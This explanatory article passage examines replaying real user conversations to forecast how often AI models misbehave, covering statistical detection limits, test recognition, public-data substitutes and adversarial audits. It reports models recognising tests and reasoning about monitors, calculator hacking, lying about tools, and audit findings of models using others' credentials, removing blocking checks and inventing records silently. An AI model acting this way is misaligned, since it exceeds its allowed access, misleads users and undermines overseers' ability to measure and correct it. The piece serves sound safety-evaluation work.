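Tools are hardest to imitate for agents, which may make hundreds of calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the team had another language model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had no extra information, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the replay only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could use the original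 session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. The team had spent eight rounds tuning both the simulator and the model that judged it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a share of 42% in a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether a model recognises a replay

Replays largely avoid the problem of models recognising invented scenarios as tests, because the messages come from real people. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of runs from each group of ordinary tests. It mentioned being in an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

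Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a statement published on 3 December 2026, describes models that often reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The statement adds that models may learn to spot flaws in simulated tool responses, in which case replays of agents' work would have the same problem as invented scenarios.

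### The smallest rate a replay can detect

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The research paper doesn't contain this figure, but it fits the size of the smaller samples. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain one case on average, and none 37% of the time. If 200,000 independent responses contain no cases, the upper bound on the rate is 0.0015%, or one in 67,000, which is three times as high as one in 200,000. One in 200,000 is therefore close to the smallest rate that can show up in a sample of that size, and a replay with no cases can't rule it out.

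The paper does give a limit for finding new kinds of misbehaviour, and it is less impressive. After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit searched about 700,000 conversations for problems outside the 20 categories. The team assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, the chance for each one has to be below 0.5%. A behaviour that averages 20 appearances has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the limit is

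20/700,000 = 0.00286%

or one response in 35,000. The upper bound for a known behaviour with no events in the same sample would be 0.00043%, nearly seven times lower. The audit found nothing new, but the limit holds only if it really does notice everything that appears ten times. The evidence for that is one behaviour. When the team ran the audit on a replay of GPT-5.1 after the fact, it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in that model.

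Chance also limits how closely any forecast can match the real rate. If a replay and real traffic have the same true rate and produce k₁ and k₂ events, then about 90% of the time the two measured rates will differ by no more than a factor of

e^(1.645 · √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

The GPT-5.6 system card uses this range to decide which errors are consistent with noise. Better software can't remove this part of the error. The factor is 1.26 with 100 events in each sample, 2.1 with ten, and 3.8 with three.

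### Comparing two models by replay

When two models replay the same conversations, replay faults that affect both equally cancel out in the comparison. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way and found two statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and poor responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test with a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so either change could be a false alarm.

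Most of these behaviours are too rare for a close comparison between models. With 200,000 responses from each model, the higher rate must be at least 0.0235% for an 80% chance of detecting a halving. Only four of the 11 kinds of disallowed content were that common in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The card's overview gives the ratio without the counts, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the difference.

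Forecasts are also harder to check over time than the method implies. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its replay software so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour rates differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

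Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the real rate was within a factor of 11 of the forecast. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to compare two good models. The errors were about 37 times as large for six misbehaviours related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

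Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge recognise deception. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

A behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. Detecting a halving of its rate requires a starting rate of about 0.047%, and most of the disallowed content in the study was rarer than that.

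Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations gives some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. The other, which they consider more cautious, is that common faults such as invented facts largely determine Petri's overall score as well. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured models from OpenAI, its developer. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

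### Behaviour that ordinary use hardly triggers

The rate of a misbehaviour in traffic is how often its trigger occurs multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when the trigger is present. Suppose one message in a million contains the trigger and the model then misbehaves every time. A sample of 200,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the model looks the same as one that never misbehaves.

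Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and reweighting the results, as Pinterest does with its daily samples. That would help if the trigger already occurs in the records and the risk score can detect it.

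Old conversations can't contain situations that arise only when a model has a new ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on a single task for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The company's December 2026 statement recommends adversarial auditing for failures that are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too serious to wait for. In these audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power look for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task and its surroundings after each attempt. The audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, RBC-Ukraine's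 report on the statement, notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real use.

Real user traffic is needed to measure how often users encounter a misbehaviour. An auditor can establish that the model is capable of it, but the rate found in an audit depends as much on the auditor's search as on the model. Suppose an auditor makes 2,000 attempts and the model misbehaves in 40, a rate of 2%. A more skilful auditor might reach 20% with the same model, while users might never create the conditions that lead to the misbehaviour.

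When an audit identifies a specific trigger, developers can combine the audit's results with a search of past traffic to estimate how often the model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves in half of the runs that contain the trigger, and the search finds the trigger in three messages per million, the estimated rate is 1.5 per million. Measuring such a rate directly would take millions of replayed responses, whereas searching existing messages requires no new responses. The estimate assumes that the trigger causes misbehaviour as often in users' conversations as it did in the audit.

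The same approach makes it much easier to compare two models on that behaviour. Both models would receive the same traffic, so only their responses to the trigger need testing, and about 55 runs of each are enough to tell a 50% failure rate from a 25% one. The comparison is unfair if the auditor worked on only one model. The auditor would have kept the conditions that made that model fail, and the other would look safer because nobody had searched for its weaknesses. Each model needs its own audit with the same budget, and then both models need new runs on everything that either audit found.
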